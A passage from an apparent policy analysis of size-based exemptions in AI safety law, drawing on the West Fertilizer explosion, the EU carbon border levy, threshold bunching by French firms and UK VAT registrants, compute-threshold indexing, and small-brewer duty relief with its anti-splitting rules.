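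Texas required amusement ride operators to have at least $1.5 million of liability cover but required none from fertiliser stores. A 2015 bill to change this failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also made a recommendation to the state's insurance regulator, and the Board's *Status Change Summary* (2021) records that it closed the matter after receiving an unacceptable response or none at all.

#### Why the safety rules missed it

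The main gap was in the lists of dangerous substances, rather than in an exemption for small businesses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has a strict standard for sites that hold more than a set amount of certain chemicals. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, though it was reactive enough to meet OSHA's own criteria. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up for lack of resources. The EPA's similar programme for preventing accidents also left ammonium nitrate off its list. The company could have stored ten times as much ammonium nitrate without triggering any duties for it under either programme.

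OSHA also exempted retailers, whatever their size. The company held 17 tons of ammonia, a different chemical that was on OSHA's list, which was more than three times the amount that normally triggers the standard. OSHA exempted the company because it earned more than half its income from sales to end users, in this case farmers. OSHA had originally expected exempt retailers to sell in small volumes, and gave a petrol station as its example. Its later guidance introduced the income test, which extended the exemption to firms that sold dangerous chemicals in bulk. By the fertiliser industry's count, the exemption applied to more than 3,800 sites that stored ammonia. OSHA tried to narrow it in 2015.

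If OSHA had listed ammonium nitrate but kept the exemption as it was, West would still have escaped the standard. The EPA's programme already covered the company because of its ammonia, so adding ammonium nitrate to that programme's list would probably have been enough. The list affected what the company planned for. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*, its plan under the EPA programme considered an ammonia leak but not an explosion of ammonium nitrate.

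Enforcement was weak as well. An older OSHA rule on storing ammonium nitrate applied to the site, but few people in the industry knew about it, and OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. After the explosion, it cited the company for nine serious violations of that rule. The Board says the company should also have reported its stock to the Department of Homeland Security. Department officials were less sure of this when they spoke to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They had not known about the stock, although the company had told Texas in 2012 that it held 270 tons. The GAO compared three government lists of Texas sites with ammonium nitrate and found 189 sites, only 17 of which appeared on all three.

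Nobody can be sure that stricter coverage would have prevented the disaster. The owners had promptly fixed other problems when regulators cited them, which suggests they would have complied. But they had repeatedly failed to follow their insurer's advice.

For AI, the case suggests that lawmakers should check the list of hazards before arguing about the size of the exemption. Many AI laws cover only general-purpose models, so they leave out biological design tools much as OSHA's standard left out ammonium nitrate. Removing every small-developer exemption from those laws would not extend them to these tools. The retail exemption also shows the danger of exempting developers by type of organisation. A category such as "retail" or "research" may suit the cases lawmakers have in mind but later exempt much riskier ones.

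### Why a 50-tonne exemption works for carbon

The European Union charges a levy on imports of certain goods, such as steel and cement, for the greenhouse gases emitted in making them abroad. A simple exemption for small quantities seems to work well for this levy. Under the EU's *simplifying and strengthening the carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2025), an importer pays nothing if it brings in no more than 50 tonnes of iron, steel, aluminium, fertiliser and cement in a calendar year. The new rules took effect on 20 October 2025, according to ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets.

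The EU set the threshold to exempt the vast majority of importers while still covering at least 99% of the emissions. This is possible because a few importers bring in nearly all the goods. Suppose 100 importers bring in 1,000 tonnes each and 900 bring in one tonne each. Exempting the 900 would exempt 90% of importers but less than 1% of the goods. The European Parliament expects the exemption to help mainly small firms and individuals.

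A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so if the levy misses 1% of emissions, it loses about 1% of its benefit, and no exempt importer can cause a disaster alone. The threshold is crude, because 50 tonnes of aluminium can account for far more emissions than 50 tonnes of cement, but this hardly matters when all the exempt imports make up only 1% of emissions.

An importer that exceeds the threshold owes the levy on everything it imports, so an importer of 51 tonnes owes it on all 51. To discourage avoidance, the EU adds up everything an importer brings in during the year and ignores artificial arrangements for splitting imports. The European Commission also tells national authorities which importers have passed 90% of the threshold. Each year it checks whether the exemption still covers no more than 1% of emissions, and it must raise or lower the threshold if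 the figure that would meet this limit differs from the current one by more than 15 tonnes. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The EU left electricity and hydrogen out of the exemption because their trade patterns and emissions differ so much from those of other goods that a single weight threshold would have needed complicated adjustments. AI lawmakers could similarly exempt general-purpose models below a compute threshold but not biological design tools, which would need their own test.

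### Would a similar exemption miss 1% of AI risk or half of it?

A compute threshold could easily match the EU's 99% if the goal were to cover training computation, because the largest developers use so much of it. But it could still miss much of the risk. Suppose three frontier companies each add a yearly chance of catastrophe of 100 in a million, and ten small labs each add 30 in a million. Exempting the small labs would miss half of the total risk. If the labs used the same amount of computation but each added only 0.3 in a million, the same exemption would miss about 1% and be as good as the EU's.

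The EU set its threshold using data from importers, who had been sending in quarterly reports since October 2023, before they owed any money. The Commission used these reports to see how emissions were distributed, and found that the previous exemption, for consignments worth up to €150, did not keep importers' duties in proportion to their share of emissions. An AI regulator could similarly ask all developers for short reports for a year or two before setting a threshold.

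To show whether large developers account for most of the risk, officials would need an estimate of the risk each model adds and the size of its developer. They could then calculate the share of total risk from developers below any proposed threshold. Nobody seems to have published this analysis for AI, but some of the data may be available. RAND and its partner rated 13 biological tools red, and they could publish how many came from developers under, say, $5 million a year or 10^23 FLOP without naming the tools. The case for an exemption based on size would be much stronger if 12 of the 13 came from large companies, but the exemption would miss most of the red-rated tools if ten came from small university labs.

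Those 13 came from a selected group, so officials would also want a random sample of models from small developers. If experts examined 300 of these and found none dangerous, officials could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such models were dangerous. That would be more than precise enough for a revenue tax. But if there were 1,100 such models, as many as 11 dangerous ones could remain, and one of them might carry more risk than all the other models combined. Sampling can therefore show that dangerous models are rare among small developers much more easily than it can show that the total risk from them is low.

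If investigators of cyberattacks routinely recorded which AI model the attackers used and who had trained or fine-tuned it, officials could see whether small teams' models caused much of the damage or whether attackers mostly used models from large companies. These records would miss undetected attacks and reveal little about kinds of attack that had not happened yet. They would still be better evidence than exists for biology, where there have fortunately been few disasters.

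### Models are harder to list and weigh

Botulinum toxin is the same substance in every laboratory, so officials can assess it once and add it to a list. AI models differ, and new biological models appear so often that a list of named models would be out of date almost immediately. Officials could instead list capabilities, such as predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity. But somebody would still have to judge whether each new model had a listed capability and was good enough at it to matter, which takes far more skill than reading the label on a drum of chemicals.

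Lists also depend on officials to keep them up to date. Ammonium nitrate explosions in Germany in 1921 and in Texas City in 1947 each killed more than 500 people, yet the chemical was still missing from both the OSHA and EPA lists in 2013. Officials would need to revise a list of dangerous AI capabilities much more often, with far less experience of disasters to guide them.

Regulators can limit waste and toxins by weight, but they can't usefully do the same for models. A site with too much waste can produce less, and a scientist with too much toxin can destroy some, but a lab can't make its virus model safe by deleting half of the parameters. The lab can restrict who uses the model or change the training data to remove a capability, but a regulator would have to assess whether either measure had worked.

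A model's danger also changes with use, for example when a general AI agent lets novices operate a specialist's tool. Similarly, the danger from a chemical can change with its surroundings. When the West Fertilizer Company's site opened in 1962, it stood among open fields. By 2013 the city had grown towards it, and there was a school about 550 feet away. The fertiliser was no more explosive than before, but an accident could hurt many more people. A storage limit that was sensible in 1962 could have been far too high by 2013, even if the company had never increased its stock.

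The city took decades to reach the site, so regulators had plenty of time to order the company to move or store less. A new AI agent could make an old biological tool much easier to misuse within weeks. A regulator can reassess the tool and require stricter checks on users if the developer runs it on its own servers, but reassessment comes too late if the weights have been published. A hazard test before publication therefore has to cover what people might do with the model once better agents are available, which is much harder to judge than whether a drum holds more than a kilogram.

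## Setting the threshold and predicting who will stay below it

After choosing what to measure, lawmakers still have to set a threshold. If they count the firms above a proposed revenue threshold, they will probably overestimate how many the law will cover, because some of those firms will find it cheaper to keep their revenue just below it. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many will do so.

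### Where growing lowers profit

Suppose a safety law costs a developer a fixed amount C each year once its revenue exceeds R, and the developer keeps a share m of every extra dollar of revenue as profit. If it stops at the threshold, it earns m × R. If it grows by x dollars beyond the threshold, it earns m × (R + x) − C. Growing pays only if m × x is greater than C, so x has to be more than

C ÷ m.

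If a developer's revenue would end up less than C ÷ m above the threshold R, it earns more by stopping at R, where C is the annual cost of the duties and m is the profit margin. If the duties cost $1 million a year and the margin is 20%, this range is $5 million wide, or 1% of a $500 million threshold. If the duties cost $150,000 a year and the margin is 10%, the range is $1.5 million wide, or 75% of a $2 million threshold.

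The percentage determines how many firms are in the zone. In many economies, the number of firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. If 500 developers have revenue above $2 million, about 286 of them have more than $3.5 million. The other 214, or 43% of the firms the legislature expected to cover, would earn more by staying at $2 million. At the $500 million threshold, only about 1% would. A low threshold meant to reach small developers could therefore miss many of them, unless the first duties are cheap. If the first duty were a notice to the regulator that cost $5,000, the zone would be $50,000 wide and contain about 2% of the firms above $2 million.

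A tax on all of a firm's revenue creates a zone just above the threshold where the firm keeps less profit than it would at the threshold. The zone is wider when the threshold is higher, because the firm owes more tax as soon as it crosses. For a tax rate t, a threshold R and a pre-tax profit margin m, the zone is t × R ÷ (m − t) wide. A 2% tax that began at $500 million would create a zone of about $56 million for a firm with a 20% margin.

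The margin in these formulas is the profit on extra sales, which may be well above a company's average. A software company that keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar would have a zone of $1.25 million instead of $5 million. Growth rate also matters. A startup that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $505 million in about five days, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to stop growing to save $1 million. At the same growth rate, going from $2 million to $3.5 million would take about ten months.

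However, shrinking often costs firms less than the formula suggests, because their last few sales or hires add little profit. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, give an example in which a rule for firms with 50 or more employees adds 1% to labour costs, plus a small fixed cost. The rule would cost a firm with 60 employees about two-thirds of one worker's wage in total. Yet firms in the example avoid every size between 49 and 60, and one that would otherwise have hired 61 people stops at 49.

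### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, economists first estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. Firm sizes tend to follow a power law, which means that the number of firms falls with size along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Economists often fit this line to the data, extend it through the threshold, and compare it with the actual counts.

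For example, the line might predict 400 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 330 with 50 to 54, while the actual counts are 520 and 210. That is 120 more firms than expected just below the threshold and 120 fewer just above it. If the data go back far enough, economists can also compare the distribution before and after the rule began, which helps rule out other explanations, such as a habit of reporting round numbers.

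A regulator can also use bunching to check what firms say about their costs, which is useful because firms surveyed about compliance have a motive to guess high, as Bradford pointed out. If the gap above a revenue threshold is $5 million wide and the margin is 20%, firms are behaving as if crossing the threshold cost them about $1 million a year. The regulator would then have reason to question an industry claim of $10 million. But the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changes at the threshold, such as the loss of a subsidy for small firms, and it reflects only what managers think crossing would cost.

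### French firms with 49 employees

France has one of the best-studied thresholds. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano and colleagues used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. They found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, a dip just above it, and fewer firms than the power law predicted at every larger size.

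This last finding indicates that the cost of the rules mostly rises with the number of workers. A purely fixed cost would produce a bulge and a dip, but the line would then return to its old level, because a fixed cost hardly matters to a firm with 5,000 employees. A cost that grows with each worker makes all the larger firms smaller. Garicano and colleagues concluded that the rules act mostly like a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the 3.4% loss comes from unemployment, because French wages cannot fall enough to offset the extra cost of hiring.

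Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used the same threshold to study patents. The share of firms that innovate rises with size but drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because that drop could have other causes, they also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They estimate that the regulation reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

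The French labour rules discouraged only incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm willing to cross the 50-employee threshold will try for a large advance, because a small one would bring all the new costs while leaving the firm only slightly above the threshold. If AI developers behaved similarly, a size threshold might discourage modest product improvements but do little to prevent a breakthrough, which could be more dangerous. This is speculative, because French industry under labour rules is a very different setting from AI development.

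### Shrinking or misreporting

A firm can appear in the records with 49 employees because it stopped hiring or because it misreported its headcount. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, think misreporting explains much of the bulge of French firms just below 50 employees. Most earlier studies used the headcount that employers report on their tax returns. When Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu instead calculated each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to falsify, the peak at 49 disappeared.

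Many employers get their headcount slightly wrong even when they have no reason to misreport it. About half of firms well below the threshold reported too few employees, but about 70% of firms close to it did. Suspiciously, under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, by exactly two among firms that had 51, and so on, each time giving a reported headcount of 49. Some firms with more than 70 employees still claimed 49.

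Under-reporting their headcount seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the true headcount did, although the law depended on the true one. Employers ran little risk, because the tax office did not use the headcount to calculate most taxes and so rarely checked it. Unions and workers usually could not see the records needed to work out the legal figure. In one case, a firm and its workers disagreed about whether it had employed 49.98 or 50.31 people in November 2004, and the courts did not finally settle the matter until 2017.

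Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms declaring 49 employees went on to grow about as fast as those declaring slightly more. They accept that the duties are costly. Firms that declared 50 or more made about €1,100 less profit per employee, or roughly €55,000 a year for a firm of 50. Firms below the threshold earned €6,400 per employee, so a firm would need about nine more employees to make up the difference. But falsely reporting 49 employees costs a firm much less than turning away the business that nine more would bring.

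Garicano and colleagues had also checked their results against social security data and still found a break at 50, though a weaker one. They argue that their estimate depends more on the shortage of large firms than on the peak at 49. Even so, Askenazy and colleagues' evidence makes a loss of 3.4% of GDP look too high. Their evidence weakens the innovation study less, although that study also used declared headcounts. Larger firms innovate more often, so if some firms claiming 49 employees were actually larger, they should have raised the share of innovators in that group rather than lowered it. However, firms that lie about their size may also differ in other ways.

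For an AI safety law, misreporting is probably worse than shrinking, because a developer that misreports its size avoids the duties without changing its model. The French experience suggests that a regulator should measure size using records that developers already keep accurate for other reasons, such as audited revenue or cloud computing bills, and should check firms that report a figure just below the threshold.

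### Sales tax, carbon permits and securities rules

British firms must register for value-added tax once their turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2019/20. *The VAT cliff edge* reports official figures showing that 4,445 construction firms had turnover between £84,000 and £85,000 that year, while only 1,425 had turnover between £85,000 and £86,000.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that almost half of the firms below the VAT threshold had registered voluntarily. A registered firm can reclaim the VAT on its own purchases, and its business customers can usually reclaim the VAT it charges them. Bunching just below the threshold is therefore more likely among firms that buy little and sell mostly to the public. Some AI developers might similarly volunteer for safety checks if hospitals or governments preferred to buy from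 developers that had passed them, but a lab that gives its model away lacks this incentive because it has no customers to reassure.

British evidence suggests that firms stay below the VAT threshold both by limiting their real activity and by misreporting sales. The latest version of *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* finds that turnover growth, which averages seven percent, slows by up to two percentage points near the threshold. An earlier version put the slowdown at one point. Growth in firms' costs also slows, which suggests that much of the slowdown is real, because a firm that only hid its sales would have no reason to cut its purchases. But *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016) also found some signs that firms under-report sales to stay below the threshold.

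One exemption in American securities law measured a company's size by the market value of its shares. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares were spared some of the costly financial checks in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Kaplow cites a 2009 study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who found that exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news than comparable firms. Each of these can hold down the value of a company's shares. Firms will change whichever part of the measure costs them least to change, even though lawmakers may expect them to sell less.

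California's carbon market exempts facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, compared emissions in 2011, before the market began, with those in 2013. More facilities were just below the threshold in 2013, but the increase almost disappeared when Oumarou left out the new ones. Existing facilities would have found it expensive to change their equipment, while new ones could choose theirs with the threshold in mind. The evidence is a little shaky because a formal test found a break at the threshold in only some of the later years.

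AI developers are more like the new facilities. They decide how much computation to use each time they train a model, so even an existing company can plan its next model around a new law.

### When a gap between small and large firms is worth having

*Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) shows that even the best available tax can produce a shortage of mid-sized firms. In its model, the government pays a fixed cost to collect tax from each firm and can exempt firms whose output is at or below a cutoff. Some firms that would have been slightly larger shrink to the cutoff to avoid the tax, leaving no firms between the small and the large. Taxing every firm would close this gap, but the government might then spend more on collecting from the smallest firms than the money was worth.

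Suppose a firm owes $5,000 in tax, collecting it costs the government $1,000, and a dollar of public money is worth $1.10 of private money. If the firm is already below the cutoff, exempting it saves it $5,000 and costs the government $4,000, worth $4,400, so society gains $600. But if the firm gives up $4,900 of profit to get below the cutoff, it gains only $100 while the government still loses the equivalent of $4,400, so society loses $4,300. The exemption is then worthwhile only if there are more than seven firms already below the cutoff for each one that gives up profit to get there.

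This is roughly why Dharmapala and colleagues find that a cutoff does harm if it exempts very few firms. Almost all the exempt firms will have shrunk to qualify, and shrinking costs them most of what they save. A higher cutoff can raise welfare when the tax brings in little more than it costs to collect. They stress that this result is theoretical and gives little idea of how large the gap should be. They also suggest lower taxes for firms just above the cutoff, so that fewer of them shrink.

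Their model is about raising revenue, and none of the firms in it can cause a disaster. Kaplow showed that with a safety rule, whether shrinking is good or bad depends on the harm the smaller, unregulated firm still does. A compute tax on small labs fits the model well, because it would raise little more than it cost to collect. But a legislature shouldn't use the result to justify a high threshold for safety duties.

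### Which AI developers are near a threshold

Nobody seems to have published a test for bunching among AI developers, and there may not be enough of them to test. The stricter duties in California and New York apply only to companies that have paid for a training run of around $200 million, so probably only a few have revenue close to the $500 million threshold. Such a company could delay a contract or book sales in a different year, but this would help very little if it is growing quickly.

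Developers can probably adjust their training computation more easily. A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut the run by about 9% and save perhaps $20 million in computing, as well as the cost of the duties. It would lose little performance, because noticeable gains usually require several times more computation. It could also put more effort into improvements after training that the law does not count. The small difference in performance also limits how much safety the public would lose from this bunching. A model just below the threshold is about as dangerous as one just above it, so if the law can safely exempt the first, it probably does not need to cover the second.

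Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this. French economists had hundreds of thousands of firms to study. Perhaps a dozen models a year come within a factor of two of a compute threshold, so finding three more than expected just below it could be chance. Measurement error is also a problem. In simulations by Garicano and colleagues, a bulge that was clear when reported sizes were typically off by about 16% became almost invisible when they were off by about 65%, and outside estimates of training compute could easily be that far off. A regulator would need developers' own figures, preferably including some from before the law took effect.

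#### Biological models are nowhere near the line

Even the largest biological models with known training computation used about a hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a lab that used 10^21 FLOP is 100,000 times below it. These labs have no reason to limit their computation to stay exempt. A regulator that looked for developers bunching just below the threshold would find none of these labs there and might conclude that the threshold was working well, even though the law did not cover them. Because these laws cover only general-purpose models, the labs could use far more computation and still be exempt.

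If lawmakers set a compute threshold low enough to cover biology models, developers bunching just below it could become a serious problem. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million, a run of 10^23 costs about $200,000 and one of 10^21 about $2,000. Safety duties costing $150,000 would add 75% to the cost of the 10^23 run and would be 75 times the cost of the 10^21 run, so a lab near a threshold at either size would have a strong reason to train a slightly smaller model. Even duties costing $1 million would add only about 0.5% to the cost of a 10^26 run.

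A threshold based on a lab's budget would raise a similar problem. A lab that lives on grants makes no profit, so the margin in the formula means little. But suppose a lab with a budget of $1.9 million is offered a $300,000 grant, and crossing $2 million would bring duties costing $150,000. Half of the grant would go on compliance. The lab might turn down the grant or ask the funder to spread it over four years to keep its budget below $2 million. Neither would make its existing models safer. The funder could solve this by paying for the safety work separately, as long as the law did not count that money towards the lab's budget.

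### Keeping the threshold up to date

A revenue threshold gets stricter over time if nobody adjusts it for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $500 million threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Linking the threshold to a price index solves this. More AI companies will still cross it as the industry grows, but that is no reason to raise it further if its purpose is to identify companies that can afford to comply.

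A compute threshold is harder to index because its two purposes require adjusting it in opposite directions. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers and would have to rise to keep exempting them. But algorithms also improve, so the models just below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

At the rates assumed earlier, the price of computation halves every two years and the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Over three years, a regulator would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 2.8 × 10^26 to keep the cost of a run at the threshold the same, but lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24 to keep the ability of a model at the threshold the same. The second figure is about 76 times lower than the first, so no single index can produce both. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator make only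 the first adjustment.

If a revenue or spending test already protects small developers, lawmakers can lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, except where the models this would cover are no more capable than ones attackers can already get elsewhere. Covering those models would add little safety. Without a financial test, lowering the threshold extends the law to smaller companies, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of this they could accept.

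Reviews can also check how much harm the threshold exempts. California has kept its carbon threshold at 25,000 tonnes. According to Oumarou, an average of about 40% of facilities were below it between 2008 and 2021, and they produced 1.12% of emissions. By 2020, half of facilities were below it, producing 1.5%. That share is still small, but the EU's rule for its carbon levy, which limits the exempt share to 1%, would probably have required a lower threshold. For AI, the reviewer would need to test a sample of exempt models, including some far below the threshold. If the dangerous ones were biological tools outside the law's scope, changing the threshold would not help.

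Regulators also have to decide how long a firm must be above the threshold before its duties begin. For most of the period from 2002 to 2015, a French firm had to set up a works council only after it had employed at least 50 people for at least 12 months out of three years, and it then had another 12 months to comply. This spared firms that crossed the threshold only briefly, and a similar delay would be reasonable for an AI company's annual audit. But it would defeat the purpose of a check required before a lab publishes a model's weights, because copies would be widespread two years later.

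## Giving small producers relief: what excise duties on beer and firearms show

The United States has taxed small brewers at a lower rate since 1977, and Britain since 2002. Both had to decide how the relief should end as a brewer grows and how to stop a large brewer from posing as several small ones. A compute tax with relief for small labs would raise the same problems.

### Half-price duty in Britain

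British brewers asked for a sliding scale of duty in the 1980s, and the country's competition authority recommended one in 1989. The government introduced it in June 2002. HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief* (2021) explains that a brewery making up to 5,000 hectolitres (500,000 litres) a year paid half the normal duty on all its beer. A bigger brewery got the same cash saving as one making 5,000 hectolitres, equal to the normal duty on 2,500 hectolitres.

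Until 2004, a brewery lost all its beer duty relief once it produced more than 30,000 hectolitres, so one more hectolitre could cost it about £128,000. The government then removed this cliff by withdrawing the relief gradually between 30,000 and 60,000 hectolitres.

Many brewers still complained of a "cliff edge" at 5,000 hectolitres. A brewery that passed that point kept all the relief it already had, so there was strictly no cliff edge, but the duty on each extra hectolitre rose from half the full rate to the full rate. For beer of average strength, the full rate was about £80 a hectolitre. HM Treasury estimated that the average brewery's cost of making one more hectolitre, including duty, rose from about £140 to £180 at the threshold. Several brewers said they could sell a hectolitre for about £158. At that price, the average brewery would have made about £18 on its last hectolitre below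 the threshold and lost about £22 on the first one above it.

Large breweries have lower average costs, which can eventually make up for the lost relief. But the review estimated that a brewery making beer of 4% strength would have to grow to about 113,000 hectolitres before its average costs, including duty, fell back to their level at 5,000. It called this a "growth trap", but warned that the exact figure was only illustrative. In a 2019 survey, about three-quarters of breweries below 5,000 hectolitres were happy with the scheme, compared with 16% of those between 5,000 and 60,000. One brewer admitted to keeping production just under 5,000 hectolitres, although its equipment could make 6,000.

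### A growth trap with no bulge

If many brewers had done the same, breweries would have bunched just below the threshold, as French firms do at 49 employees. Tax officials looked for bunching and found no clear sign of it. In 2019 about 45 breweries made between 3,001 and 4,000 hectolitres, 35 made between 4,001 and 5,000, and 180 made more than 5,000. If the number of breweries above a given size were inversely proportional to that size, there would have been about 45 in the group just below the threshold, slightly more than the actual 35.

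These figures are crude because officials estimated production from duty returns, and a band 1,000 hectolitres wide could include a few breweries producing 4,990 without showing them separately. Still, a 30% jump in the cost of growing ought to have had a clearer effect. Perhaps costs differ so much between breweries that the average describes few of them. Equipment also comes in large sizes, and a brewery that has bought a plant that can make 10,000 hectolitres may not want to leave half of it idle.

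Larger breweries did not vanish either. The number making more than 20,000 hectolitres was 55 in 2002 and about 60 in 2019, although the country brewed a third less beer. But a trade association's figures show that breweries making between 60,000 and 500,000 hectolitres fell from 19 in 2005 to 12 in 2017. The case that the old scheme held brewers back therefore depends mostly on cost surveys and individual stories. The economists Geoff Pugh and David Tyrrall doubted that the cost surveys were robust enough to justify a major change, according to HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief Technical consultation response* (2021). Their doubt seems reasonable, even though an association of mainly small brewers endorsed their paper.

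### More breweries, but not richer ones

The number of breweries in Britain rose from about 450 in 2001 to 1,900 in 2020. HM Treasury thought it more likely than not that the relief had helped increase the number, but it had been rising since the 1980s, and most of the growth came between 2009 and 2017. Small breweries also multiplied in countries with different taxes. In England, the number of spirits producers rose from 23 to 228 between 2010 and 2019 with no relief.

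Pugh, Tyrrall and their colleague John Wyld found that new breweries opened faster after 2002 but were no more likely to survive. They inferred that the relief had not made these breweries more profitable. They had predicted this in 2001. Small brewers sell mostly to pubs and wholesalers with more bargaining power, and as new brewers entered the market, these buyers could push prices down until they captured most of the tax saving. In a 2003 survey, 41% of eligible breweries said they had used the relief to make their prices more competitive. Cloud companies might capture some of a tax relief for AI labs in the same way, although they would gain little from a relief worth $100 a lab.

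The relief also grew without anyone deciding to increase it, because it was a percentage of the duty and rose whenever the duty did. Its cash value per unit of alcohol rose by 60% between 2002 and 2020, while beer prices before duty rose by 37% between 2002 and 2019. Total spending on the relief rose from £15 million to £65 million a year.

### The taper of August 2023

In 2020 the government said it would start withdrawing the relief at 2,100 hectolitres. After small brewers objected, it raised the starting point to 2,500. Under the model it published in November 2021, the duty on each extra hectolitre rises in steps, from 50% of the normal rate to 55%, 75%, 85% and then 100%. Above 30,000 hectolitres it is about 107%, until the relief runs out at 100,000. The table shows the resulting average rate, based on figures in HM Treasury's response.

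| Hectolitres a year | Share of full duty, old scheme | Share of full duty, 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 63.8% |
| 20,000 | 87.5% | 74.4% |
| 30,000 | 91.7% | 82.9% |
| 60,000 | 100% | 95.1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

Breweries between 2,500 and 5,000 hectolitres pay a little more, and those between about 5,000 and 100,000 pay less. A campaign group quoted by Beer Today said the higher starting point had protected around 70 of the smallest brewers from bigger bills. But a smoother taper costs more because it gives relief to firms that are no longer very small. In this model, breweries making 20,000 to 30,000 hectolitres save the most, about twice what they saved before. Meg Hillier, an MP who met the minister responsible, reported that the change would cost about £15 million in revenue, but did not say over what period.

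*Alcohol Duty*, the law that took effect on 1 August 2023, keeps the steps but measures producers by the pure alcohol they make instead of the volume of drink. The relief covers all drinks weaker than 8.5% alcohol, for producers making up to 4,500 hectolitres of pure alcohol a year, or roughly 107,000 hectolitres of ordinary beer. The law also sets the relief in pounds, so a rise in duty no longer increases it automatically.

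It is still unclear whether the new taper has helped breweries grow. In April the government announced a study, described in *Evaluation of Alcohol Duty Reforms* (2026), that will examine whether withdrawing the relief more smoothly removed barriers to growth. The government asked for evidence by 1 June but set no date for the report.

### Sixty thousand barrels at $3.50

The American relief is simpler. Under the Internal Revenue Code, brewers pay $16 a barrel (31 gallons, or a little over a hectolitre) on their first 6 million barrels and $18 on the rest. A brewer that makes no more than 2 million barrels a year pays only $3.50 on its first 60,000. This saves it $12.50 on each of those barrels, up to $750,000 a year.

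American relief for small brewers began at $2 a barrel in 1977, when they paid $7 and others paid $9. In 1990 Congress doubled the main rate to $18 but left the small brewers' rate at $7, so the relief rose to $11. Britain's relief also grew, because lawmakers had tied it to the main rate. A legislature that wants relief to keep a steady value has to set the saving itself as a fixed amount.

The 2-million-barrel limit denies the relief to the biggest brewers, but it creates a cliff. A brewer that sells 2 million barrels owes $31.25 million, and making one more would add about $750,000, or 2.4%, to its tax. That is much less than the doubling of duty on extra beer that a British brewery used to face at 5,000 hectolitres. A cliff does less damage when it comes at a size where the relief is small compared with the total tax bill.

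### Counting related firms as one

Suppose a brewer makes 300,000 barrels a year and saves $750,000 from the $3.50 rate. If it could split into five companies making 60,000 barrels each, all its beer would qualify for that rate and the saving would rise to $3.75 million.

The tax code prevents this by treating companies under common control as one brewer. The group must stay within 2 million barrels in total and share a single 60,000-barrel allowance. For beer, more than 50% common ownership is enough to group companies, while other parts of the code often require at least 80%.

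The code also groups firms that produce beer under a licence, franchise or other arrangement, even if they have different owners. Otherwise, a brewer could hire independent breweries to make its beer and use their allowances. *Single Taxpayer Rules for Credits and Reduced Rates* (2023), from the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), which collects the tax, gives an example. One brewery makes 6 million barrels of its own two beers and hires a second, independent brewery to make another million. For those two beers, they count as one brewer with 7 million barrels, so none of that beer qualifies for the $3.50 rate. The second brewery can still use the rate on 60,000 barrels of a beer that is entirely its own.

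Britain counts producers linked by control, family or business partnership as one. It gives no relief on drinks made under licence, and none at all to a producer that makes half or more of its alcohol that way.

Grouping can discourage sensible mergers, since two breweries that join may lose relief at once. Britain now phases in the loss over three years. The official guidance *How your business set up can affect your eligibility for Small Producer Relief* gives the example of a firm making 1,000 hectolitres of pure alcohol that merges with one making 500. The merged firm counts as making 1,000 in the first year, 1,233 in the second and 1,600 in the third, although by then it really makes about 1,900. To prevent abuse, firms that separate and merge again within seven years get no second transition.

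### University spinouts and affiliated startups

A compute tax would need similar rules. At the rate used earlier, $100 million for 10^27 FLOP, a company that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would owe $1 million, or $900,000 if the first 10^24 were exempt. Without a grouping rule, it could avoid the whole tax by setting up ten subsidiaries, each of which trained the model for 10^24 FLOP and passed the weights to the next. A test of common ownership would stop this, and a rule about licences and other arrangements would stop ten cooperating startups from doing the same.

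University spinouts would fall mostly under the second rule. Suppose a professor's startup, 10% owned by the university, licenses a protein model from the university lab that built it and trains it further. The startup and the university are not under common control. Under a rule like the American one for beer, the two would probably still share one allowance for that model, because both trained it under a licence. The startup could use its own allowance for unrelated models.

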